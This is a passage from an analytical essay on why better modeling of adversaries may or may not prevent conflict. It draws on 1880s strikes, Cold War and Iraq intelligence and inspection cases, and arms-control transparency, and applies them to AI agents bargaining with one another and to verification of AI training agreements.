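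Self-serving bias could explain the refusals, but so could hard bargaining. Farber and White think patients feared the risk of a trial more than the hospital did. If so, the hospital could reject a fair estimate because it expected to settle for less, which it often did.

A negotiator who understands the opponent well may also fight because the people it represents don't understand the opponent. Cramton and Tracy describe a 1969 theory by Ashenfelter and Johnson in which union leaders know that the firm can't pay what their members expect. If the leaders recommend a low wage, the members may accuse them of betraying them. So the leaders call a strike, and the members lower their expectations as it continues. AI agents that bargain for people could face the same difficulty, because an accurate model of the other side would prevent a fight only if the agent's owner trusted the model.

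### Fighting where courts don't enforce agreements

Courts and labor law shaped most of the disputes described so far. The hospital was legally required to open its records. American workers could hold out on the old terms because the law kept those terms in force. A patient who settled could expect the hospital to pay because a court could enforce the agreement. AI systems that aren't subject to a common court would lack these legal supports unless they could build substitutes.

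The closest parallel in the records is the United States in the 1880s, when courts in most states would not enforce labor contracts. In June 1884, nearly 1,800 coal miners in Ohio's Hocking Valley walked out over a wage cut. The mine owners expected them to give in quickly, so for two weeks they only waited. The strike lasted almost ten months and ended when the miners accepted the owners' terms.

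In *Wage Strikes in 1880s America*, Geraghty and Wiseman (2007) tested whether strikes over pay were wars of attrition. They used government records of strikes in 13 states from 1881 to 1886 and focused on 1,108 wage strikes for which they could determine the size of the pay change at stake. Workers won more often when they could hold out more easily, for example in warm weather or where unemployment was low. Strikes lasted longer when more money was at stake and when the two sides looked evenly matched.

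Screening and signaling fit the strike data much less well. Each extra day on strike lowered the eventual daily wage by less than 0.14 cents. If a strike stopped all production, an average firm would have needed more than 16 months of lower wages to make up for one lost day, so a sensible firm would not hold out just to show that it could not afford higher wages.

The test has weaknesses. The records give the size of the disputed wage change only when workers won a raise or failed to stop a cut, so Geraghty and Wiseman had to leave out nearly half of the wage strikes. The two researchers also assume that firms with more equipment per worker found strikes easier to endure. If leaving expensive equipment idle made strikes harder to endure, that part of the results would count against the attrition model.

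Canadian evidence suggests that the best model depends on what the strike is about. *What Did Unions Do... An Analysis of Canadian Strike Data, 1901-14* reports that the screening model did poorly for strikes over issues other than wages, and that a model of strike waves with elements of attrition best explained the duration of strikes over several issues.

Fewer than 9% of American strikes from 1881 to 1885 ended in a compromise, compared with 36% from 1938 to 1941. One obstacle was that an offer to compromise looked like weakness, which gave each side a reason not to offer first. During a strike at a New Haven brass foundry in 1886, a representative of the workers asked the head of the employers' association about terms. The employer refused any compromise, and the strikers surrendered later that day.

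If each side had known how long the other could hold out, many of these strikes would have been shorter, because the side that was going to lose could have given in at once. But Geraghty and Wiseman also blame three problems that information alone would not have solved. The two sides didn't trust each other to keep agreements, they had no impartial arbitrator, and there was little profit to divide.

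The distrust was sometimes justified. In 1885 the Knights of Labor, then the largest American union, won a strike against Jay Gould's Wabash Railroad. The railroad reversed a wage cut and recognized the union. Gould soon began firing union officials, and when the workers struck again the next year, they lost. With a better model of Gould, the union might have predicted that he would break the agreement, but the prediction would not have given it a way to hold him to it.

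Fights like this one also affect each side's strength in the next dispute. After a failed strike, employers often blacklisted the leaders and made the remaining workers sign pledges not to organize. An employer that expects to pay lower wages for years after breaking a union may fight even if it knows exactly what the union wants and how long its members can stay out. Card and Olson proposed in 1995 that many strikes of the 1880s were really about whether workers could bargain collectively at all, which left little room for compromise.

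The evidence for Card and Olson's explanation is mixed. Geraghty and Wiseman found that strikes were shorter in states that had legalized unions, as one would expect if the two sides were fighting partly over recognition. But compromise was also more than ten percentage points less likely in those states, whereas the explanation implies that it should have been more likely. The size of the wage change still affected how long strikes lasted, so recognition can't have been the only issue.

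AI agents would also bargain much faster than unions and firms do. Hart (1989) notes in *Bargaining and Strikes* that uncertainty about a firm's profits does not by itself explain long strikes if the two sides can make offers very frequently and can't commit to holding firm. In the screening example, a union that could revise its demand every hour would lower it within hours, and a profitable firm that foresaw this would pay very little to avoid so short a wait. Hart explains long strikes by assuming a modest delay between offers and a point after which the strike starts to damage the firm's profitability.

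Agents that exchange offers in milliseconds might therefore settle this kind of dispute almost at once. But an agent that can bind itself to a demand can refuse to lower it, however fast the exchange. If AI systems are good at making such commitments, they could still have the long and costly fights that their speed would otherwise have prevented.

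## What has intelligence about adversaries done between states?

States have no common court to enforce their agreements, so in that respect they are closer to the strikers of the 1880s than to a patient suing a hospital. They also work hard to learn their rivals' capabilities and plans, so their history offers evidence about how better modeling affects conflict when agents have to protect themselves.

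*Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) used data from 1950 to 2010 to test whether countries' reconnaissance satellites affected militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Disputes with high casualties were significantly less likely between two countries when either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the association was especially strong when both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke say that satellite owners were less likely to suffer a major attack even after accounting for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

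The finding is about large, bloody disputes, and satellites may lead attackers to choose smaller or better hidden ones. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, it used soldiers without insignia. The same researchers write in Good Authority that this worked at first because it surprised Ukraine and gave other countries an excuse to ignore the seizure.

Nuclear weapons are an obvious rival explanation. For more than a decade, only the United States and the Soviet Union had reconnaissance satellites, and the third country to get them was China. All three had nuclear weapons. Because satellites and nuclear weapons nearly always occur together, statistical controls can't easily separate their possible effects on peace. Countries with satellites also tend to be rich and powerful, which may itself deter attacks. But countries with dangerous enemies have the most reason to buy satellites, which would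 make a peaceful effect harder to detect.

### Removing surprise

Early and Gartzke's main explanation is that satellites make surprise attacks harder. This differs from correcting a mistaken estimate of strength, because the chance to attack by surprise can cause a war even when neither side is mistaken about anything.

In the example with the prize of 100, A wins 60% of the time and each side loses 10 by fighting. Suppose a surprise attack raises the attacker's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. Attacking first is worth 75 − 10 = 65 to A and 55 − 10 = 45 to B. They would need a total of 110 to prefer peace to attacking first, so, as with Fearon's two gunslingers, no division of the prize satisfies both.

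Suppose a side with satellites can see an attack coming and prepare for it, so that its opponent gains nothing by attacking first.

| Who has satellites | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Peaceful divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65 | 45 | None |
| Only B | 50 | 45 | A gets 50 to 55 |
| Only A | 65 | 30 | A gets 65 to 70 |
| Both | 50 | 30 | A gets 50 to 70 |

These invented numbers match the data, in which satellites help when one side has them and help more when both do. In this example, a side also gets better terms if only it has satellites, because it can still threaten a surprise attack of its own.

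Satellites can deter an attack only if the attacker knows that its target is watching. The Lowy Institute article contrasts satellites with a spy who discovers a hidden weakness in an enemy's defenses. If the spy's government reveals what it knows, the enemy will repair the weakness, so the government is tempted to save the secret for an attack. Satellites work in the open and are hard to block, so a government can use what it learns from them in negotiations and keep watching.

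The article also explains why satellites might reduce serious disputes even when the attacker owns them. If everyone can see that the attacker has a lasting advantage, the target will usually make concessions instead of fighting. Some of the peace in the data may therefore be the result of successful threats.

The mechanism may not carry over well to AI systems. An army has to gather tanks and fuel near a border, often for weeks, while an attack by software might need no preparation that an outsider could see.

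### The missile gap

In the early Cold War, the United States knew so little about the Soviet Union that its newest maps of some regions dated from the time of the tsars. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) describes how the United States filled this gap with alarming guesses. In 1956, for example, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union had about 100 of its new M-4 long-range bombers. American U-2 spy planes then photographed the major Soviet bomber bases, and the pictures showed no M-4s.

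This reassured President Eisenhower but not Congress. The flights were illegal, so the CIA couldn't say where its information came from. Members of Congress doubted the information and kept military spending high.

The same thing happened with missiles. In February 1960, the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 missiles capable of reaching the United States by 1961. That August, the first Corona reconnaissance satellite to photograph the Soviet Union sent back its film. The estimate later fell to between 10 and 25, and by 1962 analysts had found only six.

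Muszyński-Sulima argues that the photographs ended serious discussion in Washington of a preventive attack. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, had earlier urged the president to consider striking first, and President Truman's private journals show that he thought seriously about it during the Korean War.

But Truman left office more than seven years before the first satellite film, so something else must have restrained him. It is also unclear whether anyone was close to ordering such an attack in 1960. The photographs did not stop the arms race either. The United States had more than 800 intercontinental missiles by 1964 and had deployed most of them after learning that it was not behind.

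Knowing how few missiles the Soviet Union had could also make a first strike more tempting. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen outlined a plan for a small force of bombers to make a surprise attack on Soviet nuclear bases. President Kennedy never adopted it. Muszyński-Sulima notes that the first Soviet intercontinental missile took 24 hours to prepare for launch. A satellite that photographed the preparations in time would have given Washington a chance to negotiate or to attack first.

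The new knowledge also affected the Soviets. Their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been exaggerating his missile strength to win concessions from the West. In October 1961, an American official publicly described how far ahead the United States was. Many historians think losing this bluff was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year.

Spying can also cause a crisis, as it did in May 1960 when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 and captured the pilot. Hersman, Younis and colleagues point out that a country may treat an intrusion as an act of war even if the intruder's purpose is defensive, or may mistake surveillance for preparations to strike. Eisenhower had tried to avoid this problem in 1955 by proposing that the two countries exchange plans of their military bases and allow each other's surveillance flights. Khrushchev refused. According to Muszyński-Sulima, Soviet spies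 already had little trouble getting information in the United States, so Khrushchev had less to gain from the exchange.

### Cuba, 1962

On October 14, 1962, a U-2 photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. The photographs started the crisis, but they also gave Kennedy time. He kept the discovery secret for six days while he and his advisers argued about what to do. Several advisers wanted an immediate air strike, but Kennedy eventually chose a naval blockade.

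Satellite photographs seem to have helped Kennedy stay calm during the Cuban missile crisis. Clouds had hidden Cuba from a satellite that the United States launched in September to photograph the island, but satellite photographs of Eastern Europe showed that the Soviet Union's allies were making only minor military preparations. Muszyński-Sulima credits these pictures with helping Kennedy judge, correctly, that the Soviet Union was not getting ready for a major war.

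American intelligence also missed vital facts. The Soviet Union had about 40,000 troops in Cuba, several times as many as Washington believed. American officials also didn't know that it had nuclear warheads there for short-range weapons, which it could have used against an invasion. If Kennedy had invaded, he would have known about the long-range missiles but dangerously underestimated what his troops would face.

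Good intelligence did not settle the Cuban Missile Crisis by itself. Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet missiles after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

### Israel's attacks on two reactors

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had built for Iraq near Baghdad. The reactor was publicly known and international inspectors had access to it, but it was uncertain what Iraq would later do with it. Israel's government believed that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons, and attacked before the reactor began operating, partly because bombing a working reactor could have spread radiation.

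Israel knew where the reactor was and when it would start, which let it attack at the best moment. Its forecast of Iraq's plans is harder to judge. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later argued, using Iraqi sources, that Iraq had not yet firmly decided to build a bomb and that the attack led it to start a determined secret program. If she is right, Israel had excellent information about the reactor but understood Iraq's intentions less well.

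The Syrian case depended much more on secret intelligence. In 2007, Israel obtained photographs taken inside a building in the Syrian desert, which showed a North Korean-type reactor. Israel shared the evidence with the United States and asked it to bomb the site, but President George W. Bush preferred diplomacy. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building held a reactor but much less confident that it was part of a weapons program, because they had not found the other facilities such a program would need. Israel bombed the building that September.

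The two governments therefore made different choices with much the same evidence. Israel had more to lose from a nuclear-armed Syria, but without the photographs it might not have known there was anything to attack until the reactor was running.

An accurate prediction may also have kept the attack from growing into a war. Israeli leaders expected that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would be less likely to retaliate if nobody humiliated him in public, so they kept quiet about the attack. Assad denied that there had been a reactor and did not strike back.

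### Ukraine, 2022

By late 2021, Russia could not hide the forces it was gathering around Ukraine. In January 2022, the Good Authority article suggested that an invasion without surprise would have to be so large that its cost and risk might make Vladimir Putin hesitate, but he invaded the next month.

The warnings were unusually accurate. In a later article for 360info, Early and Gartzke write that American and British officials several times predicted how, when and where Russia would attack, which forced Russian commanders to change their plans. But Putin had openly used the possibility of an invasion to make demands of NATO, and many observers thought he was bluffing. Photographs of tanks could not show whether they were right, because he would have needed the tanks for a bluff as well as for an invasion.

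Some governments failed to predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine because they correctly judged how costly it would be. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to be enormously costly and had concluded that Russia would choose another option. Russia attacked because its leaders expected an easier war, so predicting the invasion required predicting their mistake as well.

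The Russian government needed a better model more than any other government did. Western photographs of Russian tanks could not correct Putin's view of how hard Ukrainians would fight, and he would have had little reason to believe Western officials about that.

The intelligence did not prevent Russia's attack on Ukraine, but it made the attack less successful. Because the attack was not a surprise, Western governments could respond quickly with sanctions. American satellite images also helped Ukraine's defense.

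The 360info article replies that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails. That is reasonable, since one war does not refute a statistical association. But the article also gives Russia's superior surveillance as part of the reason Putin wasn't bluffing. This fits poorly with the finding that an attacker's satellites also make serious disputes less likely.

### Able Archer, 1983

In November 1983, NATO practiced moving from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the popular account, Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first. Historians disagree about whether this is true.

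In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the Soviet KGB, told his officers that their main objective was to detect preparations for a nuclear strike. The resulting program, RYaN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), had agents abroad report in 1983 on matters such as blood supplies and plans to evacuate leaders. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents, also quotes a Soviet military journal that described NATO's 1983 exercises as hard to distinguish from preparations for a large attack.

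*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) argues that the danger was real. The wider series of exercises included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe, and aircraft left their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. The main evidence is a 1990 report by a board that advised the US president on intelligence. The report describes Soviet helicopters moving nuclear weapons from storage to military units during the exercise. The board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger."

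If this account is right, an effort to predict an attack helped create the danger. RYaN included a computer model that weighed 40,000 factors, and it soon showed Soviet power falling to 45% of American power. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. Moscow could then have mistaken the reports it had requested for independent evidence.

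In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles uses documents from the Soviet Union's former allies to reject most of this. He finds that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence said that the central decisions about RYaN had yet to be made, and officials did not settle its list of 292 warning signs until 1986.

Miles also shows that East German intelligence understood the exercise well. Its analysts knew the script in advance and wrote that the planned escalation did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. An East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no sign that NATO was preparing for war. Soviet officers listened every hour to a test signal on NATO's nuclear communications system and believed they would recognize a real launch order. Their alert ended on November 9, just as the exercise moved on to the use of nuclear weapons,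 when a disguised attack would have been most likely. The Soviet Politburo's next meeting dealt only with domestic matters.

The two sides even disagree about what Andropov meant when he told the head of East German intelligence in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. The National Security Archive treats the remark as a sign that he thought an attack was possible, while Miles takes it as evidence that he thought American leaders understood the risks.

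Both sides have problems with their sources. Many Soviet records remain secret, and East German intelligence officers destroyed many files in 1989 but kept some that made them look competent. Much of the evidence for a war scare consists of American judgments about what Soviet leaders believed. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, warns that even senior American officials could be wrong about this.

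Some Soviet units went on alert. In a memo republished by the National Security Archive (2025), Leonard Perroots, an American general who served in Europe in 1983, wrote that one Soviet air army's alert included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. But the evidence does not support the claim that Soviet leaders nearly launched an attack, and the Archive acknowledges that there is no sign of an imminent launch.

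Perroots had advised against raising the American alert level in response. An essay in War on the Rocks points out that, by his own account, he saw nothing unusual in the Soviet interest in the exercise at the time and became alarmed only years later. Two senior CIA officials who replied to his memo thought that another officer might have recommended an alert, with serious consequences. Each side could have treated the other's precautions as a threat and responded with more of its own, which is a more plausible danger than a deliberate Soviet attack.

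If Miles is right, Able Archer is mainly a case in which good intelligence kept people calm. But Torigian notes that President Reagan's belief in a Soviet war scare was one reason he sought a more stable relationship with Moscow. His exaggerated idea of how frightened Soviet leaders were may therefore have made war less likely.

### The crises nobody recorded

The cases suggest that intelligence calms a government when it shows that a rival is weaker or less active than the government feared. It can lead to an attack when it confirms the fear and also reveals a target that will soon be harder to destroy. Knowing about an attack in advance may not prevent it if the attacker is the one making the mistake.

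These cases can't show which effect is more common, because historians write about wars, crises and air strikes. The false estimate of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion, for example, has a large literature. When a government looks at photographs, sees no sign of an attack and does nothing, there is little to write about. Dino Brugioni, a senior American photo analyst, recalled that satellite pictures were useful in crises from the Six-Day War of 1967 to the Sino-Soviet border conflict. Muszyński-Sulima repeats the claim but notes that Brugioni did not explain how the pictures helped.

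Intelligence can also do harm that stays hidden. A country that gives in to a well-informed threat may never admit it, and an attacker has good reason to conceal how it found its target. Israel did not officially acknowledge bombing the Syrian reactor until 2018. In 2025 the US State Department even removed 15 pages about Able Archer from an official history it had released four years earlier.

Early and Gartzke partly avoid this problem because their comparison includes countries that never fought. But their data can't show whether those countries stayed at peace because they felt safer or because one of them gave in.

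## Would advanced agents let themselves be modeled?

AI systems could learn something about each other by watching from outside, without each other's consent. But much of the case that better modeling reduces conflict depends on information that agents must agree to share. They would have to show rivals their code, admit inspectors or let others question copies of them, and they may have good reasons to refuse.

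### What an agent loses by being known

In the example with the prize of 100, a weak B that A believes is resolute has a reason to hide its weakness, because its share would fall from 30 to 10 if A found out. A would gain exactly what B lost, so A can't pay B for the information in a way that leaves both better off.

This changes if A already thinks B is probably weak, because a weak B then loses nothing by being identified. When B had a 60% chance of being weak, knowing its type was worth 8 to A on average. A could pay every B 4 for access, and both sides would gain. So with only two types, a weak B resists being modeled only when A's uncertainty about its type isn't causing a war.

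With more types, the two problems can occur together. Suppose some Bs would lose 20 by fighting, and A demands 80. Resolute Bs fight. The weakest Bs keep 20, but would keep only 10 if A knew their type, so they have a reason to hide it even though A's ignorance is causing wars.

An agent that opens its code also shows rivals what it values, which helps them choose threats, and exposes its habits. Suppose an AI agent should hold out for 30 but accepts 25 whenever the other side walks out three times. An opponent that met it once might never discover this, but a rival with a copy could run thousands of trial negotiations until it found the weakness, then exploit it in the real one.

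### When an agent has to be unpredictable

Some games punish predictable players even if they have no bad habits. Suppose B has two warehouses, one holding goods worth 60 and the other goods worth 30, but only one guard. A can raid one warehouse, and gets the goods if the guard is at the other. B's losses are:

| | A raids the large warehouse | A raids the small warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| B guards the large warehouse | 0 | 30 |
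| B guards the small warehouse | 60 | 0 |

If B always guards the large warehouse, A raids the small one. B would then prefer to guard the small one, so A would switch to the large one, and so on. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that the players choose at random with particular probabilities. B guards the large warehouse two-thirds of the time, so A expects 20 from raiding either warehouse (60 × 1/3 or 30 × 2/3).

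If A could predict where the guard would be, it would always raid the other warehouse. B's best option would then be to guard the large one every time and lose 30 per raid, 10 more than if it were unpredictable.

But B loses nothing if A knows only the probabilities. An AI agent could therefore show rivals its whole decision procedure, as long as it drew its random numbers afterward from a source they couldn't see. If the numbers came from a generator inside the agent, a rival with an exact copy of the agent could predict them.

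### Enough transparency, but not too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) starts from a puzzle much like Fearon's. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, although rivals could often have agreed to the same outcome without the spending. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting the other side inspect it.

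In the model, A rewards B for not arming. If B cheats, its weapons program succeeds in any period with probability λ, and everyone then sees the new weapons. If the program hasn't yet succeeded, A detects it with probability τ. B therefore loses its reward with probability λ + τ(1 − λ), so a higher τ makes cheating less attractive.

However, an inspector who checks a base for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. So τ must be high enough to deter B from cheating, but not so high that A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. No deal is possible if deterring B requires a higher τ than is safe for B.

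A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates this. If B arms in secret, it gets 60 when A doesn't notice and 20 when A notices and attacks. If B expels the inspectors and arms openly, it gets 35. War is worth 50 to A without inspections, and that value rises steadily to 70 as the chance of detection rises to 100%.

| Chance that A detects secret arming | Least B will accept | Least A will accept | Total |
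|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52 | 54 | 106 |
| 60% | 36 | 62 | 98 |
| 90% | 35 | 68 | 103 |

A and B have only 100 to divide, so they can make a deal at 60% monitoring but not at 20%, where B is too tempted to cheat, or at 90%, where A is too tempted to attack. If full inspections raised A's war payoff to 75 instead of 70, no level of monitoring would allow a deal.

Coe and Vaynman prove that without this side effect, some level of imperfect monitoring always makes a deal possible, however much B would gain by arming. So in their model, hidden arming leads to war or an arms race only because A can't commit to not exploiting what it sees. This leads B to hide, so A can't tell whether B is cheating.

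### Battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count and nobody needed inspections.

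Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections could have worked, since the Allies had already used them to supervise Germany's disarmament. But Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and it feared that inspectors would see how low its military stocks had fallen. One minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard."

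During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. By 1972, satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, and similar talks succeeded. Mobile medium-range missiles were too easy to hide from satellites. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then decided it couldn't accept such inspections of its own.

The two countries signed a treaty banning these missiles in 1987, after American negotiators had found a way for inspections to reveal less. A sensor at a missile factory would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. The treaty is good evidence that better inspection methods can help. But it is hard to say how much the sensor mattered, because Soviet leaders had also come to think that their generals were exaggerating the danger,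 and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West.

### Iraq, 1991–2003

In Iraq's case, the trade-off may have contributed to a war. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and let inspectors confirm that it had. Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons that summer, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a summary of a talk by Braut-Hegghammer. Saddam Hussein later admitted that destroying some of them without UN supervision was a mistake, as Battle's *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (2009) recounts.

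Iraq kept hiding parts of its nuclear program and most of its biological program until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. By 1996 it had suspended the programs, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. The inspectors removed most of Iraq's banned capabilities even without its full cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*.

Proving that nothing remained would have required much more access, and the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived there. The office in charge of hiding the weapons programs also handled his personal security. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz,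 report that nearly all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved these kinds of sites.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide. According to Time's summary of the CIA's later review of its own mistake, analysts believed Saddam was still lying about his weapons because he had lied about them before. Because Iraq was known to be good at concealment, a lack of evidence didn't reassure them.

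Saddam may also have misjudged how well the United States understood him. According to the journalist Steve Coll, Saddam thought the CIA was good enough to know already that he had no weapons of mass destruction (Stars and Stripes, 2024). If so, he would have seen little reason to prove it.

In December 1998, the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days in Operation Desert Fox. Inspectors did not work in Iraq again until November 2002. They found no evidence of active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programs, but the United States invaded the following March.

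Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. Whether they are right depends on why the United States invaded. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides scholars into those who think the main motive was fear of Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it was to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second group is right, even perfect inspections might not have prevented the war.

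Other accounts give different reasons for Iraq's behavior. Saddam told the FBI that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about American reprisals, according to The Irish Times' *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest*. This also fits the trade-off, with Iran as the rival that would exploit what inspectors found. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's leaders saw little chance of ending sanctions whether they revealed more or kept denying everything. They also had trouble controlling their own officials, some of whom acted as though they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995.

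### Why Saddam took the risk

Saddam had good reasons to keep inspectors out, but the Gulf War had already shown that his army couldn't stop an American invasion. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) suggests that he took the risk because he expected air strikes, not an invasion. After Desert Fox, he thought he could survive another round of strikes. In a recorded conversation before the invasion, an adviser told him that the Americans preferred air strikes to sending troops because of their experience in Somalia.

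In Schram's model, a state that is building up its power doesn't know how willing its rival is to use limited force, such as air strikes, instead of going to war. If the rival becomes better at limited strikes, the first state may take a bigger gamble because it thinks war is the less likely response. In one of Schram's numerical examples, this improvement raises the chance of war from zero to 20%.

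The explanation is plausible, though some of the evidence comes from what Saddam said in captivity, and nobody can know what he would have done if the United States had been worse at air strikes. The case also shows how opacity and poor modeling can combine, since Saddam kept secrets and forecast Washington's response poorly.

States in Schram's model also have a reason to stay unpredictable. In another example, the rival state is always willing to use limited strikes, but its opponent doesn't know whether it is more or less capable at them. The opponent wants to avoid war, so it limits its build-up to what the less capable type would tolerate. The more capable type gains 12.5% of the stakes from this uncertainty. If a publicly known improvement makes the two types more alike, the gain falls to 7.5%. War is no more likely, but the more capable type is worse off because its opponent can predict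 it better.

### Secrets that are hard to separate

Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe have studied which technologies make arms control hardest. They consider how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it is integrated into the military and the economy. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely integrated.

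*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates this by comparing missiles with biological weapons. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain valuable trade secrets. Nuclear power has some properties of each. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, but inspectors who visit it learn little about the rest of a country's forces, so many countries accept inspections.

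Daley applies this work to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare very large AI training runs in advance. A data center big enough for such a run is easy to see because it needs a lot of power and cooling. But the same chips may serve companies, spies and soldiers. To check a declared run, a monitor might need to know how many chips the data center has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. From this, the monitor could also infer how quickly the country could expand its computing power and which sites support military work.

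Better AI could make this harder. A monitor with better analytical tools can detect more violations, but it can also infer more secrets from the same data. The inspected country may then share less, leaving the monitor less certain and prompting it to ask for more access. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement less likely. The argument is careful but largely theoretical, since it concerns an agreement that doesn't exist.

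*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centers away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. Cryptographic tools called zero-knowledge proofs can also help by showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that in early 2025, such proofs of AI computations still needed enormous amounts of extra computing power and didn't hide the model's architecture.

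The trade-off could be even more severe for two AI agents inspecting each other. A country can let inspectors into a missile factory without showing them where its leader sleeps. But in a neural network, the same parameters may determine how hard the agent would fight, what it values and which tricks work on it. A rival with full access to check one of these could also study the others.

### What could push agents to open up

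Agents may have to disclose their strength if others take silence as a sign of weakness, but this unraveling works only if strong agents want to disclose it. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Branislav Slantchev and David Lindsey showing that a state may hide its military strength, even if this leads to war, because an opponent that knew about it would prepare against it. If strong agents also keep quiet, silence is weaker evidence of weakness. It can even suggest strength, as when the US government took Iraq's secrecy as evidence of weapons that didn't exist.

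Agents may also let themselves be modeled because others refuse to deal with them otherwise. Suppose a weak agent loses 20 in any dispute with a partner that knows it is weak, and one partnership in ten leads to a dispute. The agent then loses an average of 2 per partnership by being transparent, so it should accept transparency if each partnership is worth more than 2. This pressure is weaker on agents that others can't avoid, such as the only supplier of an essential part.

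Coe and Vaynman expect arms control to be easier between two open societies, because each can already see much of what the other is doing. If only one is open, it has more reason to demand inspections. The United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage against the Soviet Union, so it pressed for inspections that the Soviets resisted.

The most promising approach may be to disclose only the relevant fact, as the missile sensor did. A third party could inspect an agent and report only whether it was keeping an agreement. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and the CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq shows why they might not. Inspection by copies in a secure box might avoid this problem, as might disclosing information only to agents that have bound themselves not to misuse it, if developers can make these methods work.

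Limited disclosure can protect an agent's values, habits and random numbers. It doesn't help a weak B, because B loses 20 by revealing the fact that A needs to know. B would need something in return, such as a share of what A saves by avoiding war. Without that, agents might accept inspections that check whether they are keeping a treaty but refuse to reveal how much they would give up to avoid a fight.

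### Does hiding cause fights?

Opacity often just leaves an existing dispute unresolved. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman show that when there is no arms control deal, one side (B) refuses inspections even though the other (A) knows for certain that B is arming and B has no secret intentions to protect. B refuses because inspections would help A in a war, and A would then either offer B less or attack. Whether the two sides fight depends on how much B's new weapons would shift the balance of power and how much would be lost by letting B arm. Forcing B to accept inspections without a deal could therefore make war more likely.

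But hiding can also cause a fight if a rival mistakes an innocent secret for a dangerous one. The risk depends partly on how many harmless agents also hide things. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 agents are secretly arming, and all 100 refuse inspections. The other 900 are harmless, but 270 of them (30%) also refuse, to protect unrelated secrets. Only 27% of the 370 refusals then come from agents that are arming.

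If better inspection methods led more of the harmless agents to allow inspection, so that only 5% of them still refused, there would be 145 refusals, 69% of them from agents that are arming. A rival that attacks any agent it thinks is more likely than not to be arming would have attacked none before, but would now attack all 145. These include 45 harmless agents that are no more dangerous than they were when secrecy was common.

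## Does accurate forecasting of power shifts provoke preventive attack?

Even if inspections revealed exactly how strong every agent was, agents could still fight over how strong they expected to be later. A preventive attack is one an agent makes now because it expects to be relatively weaker in the future. Better forecasts could make such attacks more common, since an agent that doesn't foresee its decline has no reason to act on it.

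*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains how an expected shift in power can lead to war between two sides that know everything about each other. Suppose A and B have a prize of 100 to divide today and another 100 to divide tomorrow. If they fight today, the winner keeps both prizes, and the war costs each side 10. A would win with probability 0.7 today, but only 0.3 tomorrow.

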